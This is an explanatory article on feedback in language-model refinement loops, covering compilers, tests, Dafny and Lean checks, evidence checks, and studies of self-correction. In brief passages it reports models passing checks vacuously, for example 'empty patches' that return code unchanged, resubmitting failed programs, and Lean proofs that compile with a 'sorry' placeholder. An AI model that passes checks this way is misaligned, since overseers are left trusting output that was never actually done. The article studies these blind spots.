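# Verifiable and factual feedback for refining language model outputs

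## The refinement loop and its two kinds of feedback

In a refinement loop, a language model produces an output, something checks it, and a model rewrites it using what the check found. This repeats until the output passes or the budget runs out. Coding assistants often work this way. The assistant writes a function, a compiler (the program that translates source code into a form a machine can run) rejects it, and the assistant tries again with the error message added to its prompt. The same procedure works on prose, with a search engine in place of the compiler.

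The loop has five parts. A generator writes the first version. A verifier checks it, and almost anything can fill this role: a compiler, a test suite, a proof checker, another language model, or a static analyser, which inspects source code without running it and reports matches with known patterns of error or vulnerability. The verifier returns a report. A reviser, usually the same model as the generator, takes in the report and writes a new version. A stopping rule ends the process. In outline:

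```
input: task x, budget of K attempts
y := generate(x)
for t = 1 to K:
    (ok, report) := verify(x, y)
    if ok: return y
    if t < K: y := revise(x, y, report)
return failure
```

Small changes to this loop can affect results considerably. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran loops of this kind on seven benchmarks, normally giving the reviser every earlier attempt and its feedback. When they replaced the earlier attempts with a summary, coding results hardly changed, but the success rate on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, fell by 14.4 percentage points.

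### Where the loop comes from

The idea is older than language models. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) presents a tool that fills in holes a programmer has left in a program. One solver proposes a way to fill the holes, a second searches for an input on which the resulting program misbehaves, and that input goes back to the first solver. This technique is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) reports that it determined more than 1,024 integer constants in an encryption cipher after only 600 candidates. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) points out that the verifier only has to find failures and doesn't have to prove a program correct.

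*From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) describes the modern version, in which a language model proposes the programs. This version lacks the original technique's guarantee that each new candidate handles every counterexample found so far. Yen and colleagues found that some models resubmitted the failed program unchanged.

Two papers set the pattern for refinement loops in language models. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a single model write, criticise and revise its own output. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gave the model outside tools for the criticism, with Google for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematical ones. The models and scores in both papers are long out of date, but the difference between the two designs still matters.

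### Accepting and advising

A verifier does two jobs. It decides whether to accept the output, and it tells the reviser what to change. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, write this into their definition of a compiler, a function that maps a program *c* to a pair:

C(*c*) = (ok, err)

Here ok is true or false, and err is text that explains the failure, or is empty if there is none. The loop stops when ok is true and otherwise uses err to build the next prompt.

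A verifier can be good at judging whether an output is correct but bad at explaining what to fix, or the reverse. Constrained decoding, which blocks invalid code token by token as the model writes, only accepts or rejects. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues object that the model never gets a reason, so it cannot go back and fix the real mistake. Self-Refine had the opposite problem. Madaan and colleagues prompted for "actionable" and "specific" feedback, but on mathematics problems ChatGPT could not reliably judge whether its own solutions were correct. Its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and the share of problems it solved rose only from 74.8% to 75.0%. The gain rose above five points when an outside source flagged the wrong answers.

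How much is the advice worth once the verdict is right? Yen and colleagues tested this on tasks that call for specialist knowledge, which a grader marks against a list of requirements. They counted how many of the requirements failed at the first attempt a model met in its best later attempt:

| What the model received | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent fresh attempts) | 36.5% |
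| Its earlier answers and the verdict "failed" | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model without the grading list | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model with the grading list | 73.8% |

Neither a verdict alone nor a critique written without seeing the grading criteria did better than starting again. The critic in the last row could see the criteria, so some of the improvement there must come from its feedback revealing them. But a user who knows what they asked for is in roughly the same position as that critic.

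With code, by contrast, a bare verdict can help, at least for strong models. Told only that its program had failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher than it did with the same number of independent attempts, because it could work out the reason by itself. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash gained at most 3.3 points from the same feedback. For much smaller models, even factual feedback may be no better than a fresh attempt. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, gave models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters their failing program together with either facts from running it or, as a control, generic filler. With the facts, the models solved 26 of 290 problems, a net 15 more than with the filler, but they also solved 26 when the failed program was discarded and they sampled afresh.

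### Revising an answer or training the model

Everything described so far happens while someone is using the model, and leaves its weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged. A developer can also use the verdicts to change the weights. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) calls the first inference refinement and the second model optimisation.

The difference affects both what the verifier must supply and how much harm its mistakes do. A simple training recipe samples many solutions, keeps those that reach the right answer and trains on them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) traces this recipe back to a method called STaR. The verifier only has to accept or reject each solution, not explain its errors to a reviser. A wrong verdict during use spoils one answer, but a wrong verdict during training can affect every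 later answer because the model learns from it.

### Exact checks and their blind spots

An exact check is always correct about the property it tests. This requires two guarantees, which Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues call soundness (the check never accepts something that lacks the property) and completeness (it never rejects something that has it). The property may be much narrower than what the user wants, which causes most of the problems with exact checks.

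Measured against what the user wants, a verifier can err in two ways. A miss is a wrong output, or a wrong part of one, that it accepts. A false alarm is a correct output, or a correct part of one, that it rejects. The reviser's effects also come in a pair: a repair turns a wrong output into a correct one, and a regression does the reverse. Regressions are common enough to show up in the 2023 results. On a question-answering set called AmbigNQ, Gou and colleagues had ChatGPT revise all its answers and got 62.0% exactly right. When they let it revise only the answers that were actually wrong, which requires knowing the right ones in advance, the figure was 69.6%. The 7.6 points between them are the price of revising answers that needed no revision. (Whether a loop gains more than it loses depends on how these four rates combine.)

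Compilation is the standard example of an exact check on a narrow property. The result is definite, but it is weak evidence that the code does what someone asked for. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, measured this gap on programs for industrial controllers, the small computers that run factory equipment. Of 9,632 attempts by eight models, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% behaved as required, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled was wrong. The failure rate was higher on longer tasks. When models wrote programs directly, with no repair, a third of the compiling programs failed on tasks whose reference solution was longer than 80 lines.

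One of their failures shows how hard such an error can be to notice. The task was a shift register, a row of four bits in which each bit should take its neighbour's old value when a signal arrives. GPT-4o's program updated the bits in the wrong order, so all four took the incoming value at once. Starting from 1111 and shifting in a 0, it produced 0000 instead of 0111. The program still compiled and ran to the end, and its final output was even correct because a later reset cleared the register. In *Kaizen* (2026), a study of code that language models translated for parallel computing, two programs had compilation rates of 0.94 and 1.00, but both had a correctness of 0.00.

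A vacuous pass is an output that passes a check by leaving out the content the check would examine. For example, an answer with no factual claims passes a check for false claims. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) reports a similar case in software, the "empty patch", where a model asked to change some code returned it unchanged. An empty patch compiles if the original code did.

### An undefined name and a wrong birth year

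Suppose a user asks for a function that adds up prices and applies sales tax, and the model writes this in the language Rust:

```rust
fn total(prices: &[f64]) -> f64 {
    let sum: f64 = prices.iter().sum();
    sum * (1.0 + tax_rate)
}
```

The code uses `tax_rate`, but nothing defines it. This mistake is very common. *BreakGuard* (2026) sorted the compiler errors from 3,851 failing test files that a model had written, and undefined symbols accounted for 62% of the errors. To catch the mistake, the compiler needs the code, the rules of Rust and any libraries the code uses. It reports that it cannot find the value `tax_rate` and gives the line and column. After the revision, running the compiler again shows whether the error is gone.

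Suppose the user asks for a short biography of Louis Armstrong, and the model writes that he was born in New Orleans in 1900. He was born in 1901, but he gave the date as 4 July 1900, and reference works repeated it until a baptismal record turned up after his death. The error can't be detected from the sentence alone. A verifier has to pick out the birth year as an atomic claim (a short statement carrying one piece of information), find evidence about it, and judge whether the two agree. Gou and colleagues' search tool took the top web page for a query the model had written and kept at most 400 characters of it. If those characters come from an old encyclopedia, the verifier accepts 1900, which is a miss. If the draft had said 1901, the same page would have caused a false alarm, and a reviser that followed the feedback would have replaced the correct year with the wrong one, which is a regression.

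It is also harder to tell whether this error has been fixed. A second search can return a different page, and Gou and colleagues had to store their search results because Google's results changed over time. Their loop stopped early once the answer had stayed the same through two consecutive corrections. This shows only that the reviser has settled on an answer, which could still be a wrong one such as 1900.

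Deleting the faulty part removes either error without correcting it. If the multiplication by `tax_rate` is deleted, the function compiles but returns a total without tax. Similarly, deleting the birth year leaves the biography with no false date.

### Five properties compared

| Property | Compiler, undefined name | Evidence check, birth year |
|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Exact for "it compiles", in the right build environment | Depends on the source and on how well the verifier interprets it |
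| Location of the error | Line, column and missing name | The claim, once something has split the text into claims |
| Cost | One run of an existing program | Searches and model calls, for each claim |
| Outside evidence | None beyond the language and its libraries | Needed for every verdict |
| Coverage of what the user wants | Narrow | Wider, but silent on what the text omits |

Code can fail to compile because of the environment it is compiled in, even when the code itself is correct. *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (2026) sorted the compile failures of three models by cause and found that malformed code caused only 18 to 19% of them. Most came from the test set-up, such as missing parts of the surrounding project. A reviser that receives such a report will start changing code that was fine.

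The evidence check can supply a correction as well as locate an error. The compiler shows where the program uses `tax_rate`, but not whether the rate should be an argument or a constant, or what its value should be. A good source on Armstrong gives the correct year, 1901. The compiler is therefore far better for deciding whether to accept an output, but the evidence check can be better for suggesting how to correct one, if it has found the right page.

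The tradeoff between exactness and coverage seems to hold well beyond these two examples. In their survey of self-improvement methods, Chen, Wang and Qu rank the available signals from most to least reliable: proof checkers, compilers and tests, models that judge other models, and a model's confidence in itself. The less reliable signals cover a wider range of tasks. They present this as a pattern across the literature and do not measure it. If this pattern holds, most of the errors a loop can remove with certainty are not the ones a user would worry about most. In practice, it then matters where revising against a check improves outputs, by how much, and how many good outputs it ruins.

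## When checking an output can improve it

Revision can correct wrong outputs, but it can also introduce errors into correct ones. Whether accuracy rises or falls overall depends on the verifier, the reviser, and how many of the outputs were correct to begin with, a factor whose importance is easy to underrate.

### One round of checking and revising

Take a batch of items, which could be programs, answers or atomic claims, and suppose that a share *a* of them is correct at the start. Four rates describe what happens next:

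- *d* is the share of wrong items that the verifier flags.
- *r* is the share of those flagged wrong items that the reviser repairs.
- *f* is the share of correct items that the verifier flags, its false-alarm rate.
- *b* is the share of those falsely flagged items that the reviser breaks.

Items without a flag stay as they are. A correct item turns wrong only if the verifier flags it and the reviser then breaks it, which happens to a share *fb* of the correct items. A wrong item turns correct only if the verifier flags it and the reviser repairs it, which happens to a share *dr* of the wrong ones. So

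new accuracy = *a*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *a*)*dr*

and the round helps only if (1 − *a*)*dr* is greater than *afb*.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose half of a batch of programs compile (*a* = 0.5), the compiler catches every failure (*d* = 1) without false alarms (*f* = 0), and the reviser fixes 40% of the programs it receives (*r* = 0.4). The share that compiles rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. The value of *b* doesn't matter, because the reviser never receives a program that already compiles and so can't break one.

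Suppose a factual checker examines 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true (*a* = 0.9). It flags 40 of the 100 false claims (*d* = 0.4) and only 45 of the 900 true ones (*f* = 0.05), yet just 47% of its flags are correct. On average, the reviser repairs 26 of the 40 flagged false claims (*r* = 0.65) and breaks 13.5 of the 45 flagged true ones (*b* = 0.3), so accuracy rises from 90% to 91.25%. If the false-alarm rate doubles to 0.10, the reviser still repairs 26 claims but breaks 27, and accuracy falls to 89.9%.

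*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition and rearranges it to show the effect of the starting accuracy *a*. The repair rate *dr* must exceed the break rate *fb* multiplied by *a*/(1 − *a*). That multiplier is 3 when 75% of items start out correct and 19 when 95% do. At 95%, a process that breaks more than about 5% of the correct items loses accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

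Real results show the effect clearly. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, ran one round of Self-Refine on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Their percentages correspond to these counts out of 98 puzzles:

| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before revision | 17 | 83 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 27 of 81 (33%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
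| Correct answers broken | 11 of 17 (65%) | 37 of 83 (45%) |
| Correct after revision | 33 | 51 |

Both models corrected a third of their wrong answers, and DeepSeek-R1 changed a smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones. GPT-4o's score still nearly doubled while DeepSeek-R1's fell by 32 puzzles, because DeepSeek-R1 had far more correct answers to lose. A refinement method that worked well on an older model can therefore make a newer model's results worse.

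Stronger models' errors may also be harder to correct. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested models on a set of mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 was 66% accurate and corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while a DeepSeek model was 94% accurate and corrected 16.7%. The DeepSeek figure rests on only about 30 errors, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A lower correction rate for the stronger model is plausible, since a better model no longer makes the easy mistakes.

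The formula depends only on the products *dr* and *fb*, so a cautious reviser can compensate for a verifier that flags too many correct answers. But a cautious reviser also tends to fix fewer wrong answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separates a model's ability to keep right answers from its ability to fix wrong ones, and reports that prompts that strengthen one tend to weaken the other.

### Several rounds

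If the rates stay the same from one round to the next, the formula can simply be applied again to its own result. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, solved the resulting recurrence. In the notation used here, accuracy moves towards

ceiling = *dr* / (*dr* + *fb*)

and the distance to the ceiling shrinks by a factor of 1 − *dr* − *fb* each round. The starting accuracy drops out, so it affects only the direction and length of the journey. The factual checker above has a ceiling of 0.26/0.275, or 94.5%. With the doubled false-alarm rate the ceiling is 89.7%, slightly below the 90% at which the claims started, which is why revising them makes things worse.

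Yang and colleagues compared the predicted curves with five actual rounds on eight models and eight datasets, and found a close match. In those experiments, the model saw only its latest answer and had no outside feedback. The predictions are less likely to fit a factual checker, because its mistakes tend to repeat. If it misses the same 60 false claims every round, perhaps because its search engine keeps returning the same bad page, accuracy can't rise above 94% however many rounds are run, even if the checker raises no false alarms.

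With an exact check that raises no false alarms, the ceiling on accuracy is 100%. If *r* stayed constant, the batch of programs that went from 50% to 70% would reach 82% after another round and 89% after a third. In practice, the early rounds fix the easy failures and leave the harder ones, so *r* falls and progress is slower.

### Fresh sampling as the rival

An exact check also allows a much simpler procedure: throw the failed output away and generate another. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

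1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5 this is 83%. Nobody had to write a critique or read an error message.

This is the right, and demanding, baseline for any claim about revision. A loop with an exact check follows the same formula, except that the repair rate *r* replaces *p* after the first attempt. Revision therefore beats sampling only when a model is more likely to succeed using its failed attempt and the feedback than by starting over. The two rates have to be compared on the same tasks, since revision is used only on tasks the model has already failed once. İşcan's small models did no better with facts about their failure than with a fresh start, so feedback doesn't automatically give revision an advantage.

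The 83% is also too high for a mixed set of tasks. Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. The average success rate is still 30%, but five attempts now solve just under 50% of the tasks, because extra attempts don't help on the ones the model can't do. Good feedback can help most on those tasks, because it may contain something the model would not have produced in any number of attempts.

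What if the check is not exact? Then the procedure returns the first output that the verifier accepts, which may be a miss. For a single task, the chance that an accepted output is correct is

*p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

which is higher than *p* whenever *d* is greater than *f*. In other words, filtering helps as soon as the verifier flags wrong outputs more often than correct ones. This is a far weaker requirement than the one for revision. Putting the factual checker's numbers into this expression, with *p* = 0.9, gives 93.4%. Doubling the false-alarm rate, which wiped out the gain from revision, lowers it only to 93.1%. A false alarm costs one good output that the model can probably produce again, whereas revision may put a wrong output in its place. Filtering does need a correct output somewhere among the samples, and it is wasteful for long texts, where a single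 bad claim would condemn a whole page.

### The generation-verification gap

How much a model could gain by filtering its own outputs is a question about two of its abilities, producing answers and judging them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the difference a formal definition. Let *J*(*G*) be the average score of a generator *G*, and let *G*[*V*] be the same generator after a verifier *V* has reweighted its outputs, so that an output *y* to a prompt *x* has probability

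*G*[*V*](*y* | *x*) ∝ *G*(*y* | *x*) · *w*(*V*(*x*, *y*))

where *w* turns the verifier's score into a weight. In the simplest case the weight is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one. The generation-verification gap is

gap(*G*, *V*) = *J*(*G*[*V*]) − *J*(*G*)

Their example is a question about a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The model gives five answers, three of them with the correct total of $10, so its accuracy is 60%. The verifier accepts two of the correct answers and rejects the third. It also rejects one wrong answer but accepts the other, which adds an imaginary $2 bonus. Two of the three accepted answers are correct, so accuracy after filtering is 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 points. Filtering helped even though the verifier caught only half of the errors and rejected a third of the correct answers.

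Song and colleagues measured the gap on seven families of models from 2023 and 2024, including Qwen-2 and Llama 3.1. They used base models, which have not had the training that turns a model into an assistant. Each model produced 128 answers per question and judged each answer once, using one of several methods such as a score from 1 to 10. On school mathematics problems, the medium and large models generally had a positive gap if they reasoned before scoring, while the smallest models had none.

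Two other tasks gave more surprising results. On 3,610 trivia questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the four Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% correctly. Filtering moved these figures by less than one point in every case, and sometimes downwards. On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved only 8.8%, but filtering added 17 points. The three smaller ones gained nothing, although checking a finished sudoku requires only looking for repeated digits. (The largest Qwen-1.5 and Llama 3.1 models showed a gap as well.)

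The contrast makes sense because a sudoku solution contains everything needed to check it, while a trivia answer does not. A model that could not find the sudoku solution can still check one by going through the rows, columns and boxes, if it can follow the procedure reliably, which the small models evidently could not. To decide whether Louis Armstrong was born in 1900 or 1901, a model has to rely on the same memory that produced the answer. If that memory holds the date from the old encyclopedias, the model will write 1900 and then judge it correct. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use language as feedback, makes the same point that feedback from inside the model cannot identify information the model doesn't have.

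Using a different model as the verifier can help. Song and colleagues had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model judge mathematics answers from the smallest Qwen-2 model, which has half a billion parameters, and the gap was 24.9 points. When they reversed the roles, the gap was −4.1 points, so the small model's filtering made the large model's answers worse.

They also tested whether a model can keep improving by training on the answers it has accepted. The gap shrank to almost nothing after two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of every size. The models' answers also became less varied, and with many attempts per question, a model eventually solved fewer questions than before. Because the process adds no new information, a model has little left to learn from the verifier once it has learned the distinctions the verifier can make.

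### Do newer models recognise facts they cannot recall?

The claim that facts have no gap between recognition and recall now looks too strong. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer themselves, and recognition survived better when training moved on to other material. So models, like people, can sometimes recognise a fact that they can't recall.

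The same pattern appears in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models. Davidson and colleagues asked them for share index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, some of which people have written about far more than others. The models could neither recall nor recognise the answers for the most obscure items, and could do both for the best-known. For items in between, they recognised more answers than they recalled. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones.

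With those rates, the filtering formula gives an increase in accuracy from 50% to 87%. That is almost certainly too optimistic, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores, whereas a model that filters its own answers has to reject errors plausible enough for it to have produced. In another of their experiments, the models were asked whether a song held a certain place in the American charts in a given week. They were worse at rejecting the song that had held that place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. This suggests that wrong answers are harder to catch when they are close to the truth, as a model's own mistakes often are. Song and colleagues tested models on their own answers, but they used older models and different questions. It remains unclear how much of the gap in recognition would remain if a current model had to judge its own mistakes.

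Higher reasoning effort barely changed recall or overall recognition, although it made the GPT models more likely to accept statements of either kind. This fits the sudoku contrast, since extra reasoning helps when the answer can be worked out.

### Correction without outside feedback

Early enthusiasm for refinement came largely from the idea that a model could review its own work without a compiler or search engine. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), did the most to dampen that enthusiasm. Reitich re-examines its figures for GPT-4, which answered 191 of 200 school mathematics problems correctly at first and 183 after reviewing its answers. The review must have made at least eight correct answers wrong, and may have made as many as 17 wrong if it also fixed all nine original errors.

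Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which they used the true answers to select only the wrong answers for revision. This time the score rose to 195, because the model repaired four of the nine wrong answers and never touched a correct one. In the formula, this set *f* to 0 and *d* to 1. Some successes in earlier papers had depended on this sort of help, which no user has. According to Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) concluded that self-correction works mainly where reliable outside feedback exists.

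This still holds on the whole for small open models, but less so for the strongest ones. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models reconsider their answers on up to three benchmarks. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, for 10 of 28 on school mathematics, and for 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. On the passage questions, for example, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers but made 159 right answers wrong. Prompts that pushed harder for a change of answer added more errors than corrections.

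Some of Zhang's gains were large but hard to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on school mathematics, but the starting score is suspiciously low for this model. Zhang counted unreadable answers as wrong, so part of the rise could come from better formatting rather than better arithmetic. Song and colleagues had the same trouble separating the two when they trained models on the models' own accepted answers.

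Zhang also trained a small classifier to decide, from the first answer alone, whether to revise at all. For Qwen2.5-7B on the passage questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, and revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on cause and effect, where revising everything would have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, the classifier gained nothing. A selector that avoids false alarms by rarely flagging anything gives up the repairs too. (Zhang describes these comparisons as exploratory.)

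How much self-correction helps depends heavily on the type of task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on tasks including logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a formula. A model can check such an answer by putting the values back into the formula. Self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors on these puzzles and made correct answers wrong on at most 2.1% of them. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%.

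On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which requires expert knowledge, all five models improved slightly or moderately, but many of their answers changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11% to 13.5% correct while abandoning more than three quarters of its original correct answers, which looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes.

The best recent evidence on frontier models comes from Hwang and colleagues, who gave 13 of them the output of a flawed computer simulation and asked which of four system designs was best. The flaw changed the right choice in half of the cases. The models then reviewed their decisions without being told whether they had been right. Across all 13, the review corrected 179 choices and spoiled 50, and only one model ended up worse off, by a single choice. GPT-6 Astra corrected 14 and spoiled one, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and spoiled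 15, a net gain of only two.

During these reviews, however, the models could open files they had skipped the first time, and many did, so some reviews drew on new evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol had looked at the flawed part of the simulator's code in only 4% of first attempts, but in 80% of conversations by the end of the review. It made 31 corrections and 10 new errors, and much of this improvement may come from reading that code. GPT-6 Astra had read the code every time before making its first choice, so its gains are better evidence that a strong model can catch some mistakes by thinking again.

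### What outside evidence changes

An outside source can improve three of the four rates at once, provided it is more reliable than the model on the items in question. It lets the verifier catch errors that the model would have approved (*d*) and protects correct answers that the model might have doubted (*f*). If the source contains the right answer, it also makes repair easier (*r*).

In an experiment by Reitich, two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after seeing the other's working. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%, as it corrected 263 wrong answers and replaced 10 correct ones with wrong ones. Llama was the better model on its own, but it could not reliably ignore Mistral's mistakes. Its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%, with 32 answers corrected and 114 made wrong.

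An inaccurate web page can mislead a model in the same way, and the model is least able to identify the accurate page on topics where its own answers are least reliable.

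## Compilers, tests and proof checkers as feedback

Software tools provide the most dependable outside evidence for a refinement loop. A compiler checks code independently of the model's misconceptions, and a test gives the same result however confident the model was. But the tools differ in how much they reveal about the cause of a failure and how strongly a pass indicates that the output is correct.

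### What the tools report

Suppose a model writes this Python function for finding a median:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sort(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

Python has a built-in function `sorted` but no `sort`. When the program reaches the call to `sort`, it stops with a NameError and prints a traceback, a list of the calls in progress that ends with the failing line and the undefined name. Like the compiler's report on `tax_rate`, the traceback identifies the fault and its location, so the reviser has little left to work out.

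With `sorted` in place, the function runs but is still wrong. The median of an even number of values is the average of the middle two, so the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5. This function returns 3. A test that asserts the right answer fails with an AssertionError, and the reported line number is in the test. At best, the report also gives the expected and actual values, and the reviser must still find the cause in the function.

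A proof checker can cover every possible input, but first someone has to state what the program should do. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes conditions beside the code and the verifier tries to prove them automatically. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) illustrates this with a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*, which can look like this:

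```dafny
method SumN(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n && s == i * (i + 1) / 2
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which the result must satisfy. The `invariant` line states a fact that holds before and after every pass through the loop. Without it, the program still computes the right sum, but Dafny reports that it can't prove the postcondition. Dafny can therefore reject a correct program, in which case the reviser may only need to add annotations like this one.

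In Lean, a proof assistant, the author must also write the proof, usually as a series of steps called tactics. When a step fails, Lean returns an error message, the facts available at that point and the unproved goal.

| Tool | Report on failure | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Error type, line and column | The code follows the language's rules |
| Running the program | Traceback to the failing line | It didn't crash on the inputs tried |
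| Test suite | The failed assertion, sometimes with both values | The results are right on the tested inputs |
| Dafny | The condition it could not prove | The program meets its specification on every permitted input |
| Lean | The failed step and the remaining goal | The proof establishes the stated theorem |

Lean lets the placeholder `sorry` stand in for a missing proof and produces only a warning, so anyone using Lean as a verifier has to separately reject proofs that contain it. A proof also shows only that the specification is met, and the specification may be too weak to capture what the user wanted.

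### Which errors a small model can repair

The most detailed breakdown of repairs by error type comes from models small enough to run on a laptop. McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (427). A model wrote a program, the system ran it against the benchmark's tests, and if it failed, a reviser received the problem, the program and the traceback. The loop allowed up to three revisions and stopped as soon as the tests passed. These are averages over five runs:

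| Set-up | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, one attempt | 46.7% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, revising its own programs | 57.3% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, revised by Llama 3.2 3B | 57.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, one attempt | 81.5% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, revising its own programs | 85.1% | 71.9% |

Replacing the generator with a model half the size made no difference as long as the reviser stayed the same. McAndrews ran an evolutionary search over more elaborate pipelines, with several revision stages and an extra model to analyse the error. The best of them reached 59.9% on HumanEval, which was within the noise of the simple loop's score. The first attempts of a model trained for code beat every loop built from general models.

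The loop repaired some kinds of error far more often than others. The ranges cover the different set-ups:

| Error | Repaired, HumanEval | Repaired, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| SyntaxError (few cases) | 100% | 40% |
| NameError | 50–67% | 25–55% |
| TypeError | 33–67% | 22–67% |
| AssertionError | 4–24% | 7–35% |

McAndrews attributes the pattern to the reports, since an undefined name shows the reviser what to change, whereas a failed assertion shows only a symptom. This is probably right but may not be the whole explanation. A program that runs to the end and returns the wrong answer is more likely to come from a misunderstanding of the problem, which would be hard to fix with any message. Of the seven HumanEval problems that no set-up solved, five ended in failed assertions. The other two ended in NameErrors in which every model used the same non-existent name and kept using it after the traceback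 had identified it.

Failed tests give vague feedback, so one approach is to add a diagnosis step between the test and the reviser. Chen and colleagues describe FLARE, in which a small model predicts which lines are suspicious before the reviser starts.

### Stopping at the first pass

McAndrews also ran the loops without the rule that stops them once the tests pass. The reviser then received correct programs too, and damaged many of them:

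| Set-up (one run each, HumanEval) | Correct at first | Broken by forced revision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, revised by Llama 3.2 3B | 69 | 43 (62%) |
| Best design from the evolutionary search | 78 | 45 (58%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B alone | 76 | 33 (43%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B alone | 132 | 19 (14%) |

In the three setups built from general models, every forced round broke more programs than it fixed. With stopping, the same Llama loop went from 76 solved problems to 90, 92 and 93. Stopping brings the false-alarm rate to zero, so it no longer matters how often the reviser breaks correct programs.

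This fix depends on having good tests. McAndrews's loop stops when a program passes the same tests that determine its final score, so it can't stop on a program that the benchmark would later mark wrong. A programmer with a thorough test suite is in a similar position, but someone asking for a new function usually doesn't have one.

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, separated the tests used to stop the revision loop from those used to score its output. They made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model revise each of 30 faulty HumanEval programs three times under various kinds of feedback, and scored the results on tests the model never saw. They then replayed the 900 recorded sequences under different stopping rules. When the model alone decided when to stop, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. When the loop also required the visible tests to pass, the figure fell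 to 2.4%, and the share of sequences that ended with an accepted, correct program rose from 70.3% to 77.8%. So requiring the visible tests to pass helps even when different tests score the result, at least on short problems where a few visible tests catch most mistakes.

When revision continued without stopping, this model also turned some correct programs into incorrect ones. With an up-to-date traceback at each revision, 82.0% of its programs were correct after one revision and 67.3% after two. After three revisions, 85.3% of the sequences had contained a correct program at some point, but only 69.3% ended with one.

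### Reports that describe an older program

An accurate report can do harm if the code has changed since the tool produced it. For example, a coding agent may fix a bug but still have the old test output in its prompt.

To measure this, Gao and colleagues took 27 correct programs and asked models to revise each one five times with different kinds of feedback. The instructions allowed a model to return the program unchanged. These are the numbers of correct programs that each model broke, out of 135 attempts:

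| Feedback given with a correct program | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Current test results with details | 5 | 4 |
| A notice that no results were available | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text of the same length as the old report | 2 | 17 |
| Failure report from an earlier, faulty version | 12 | 34 |

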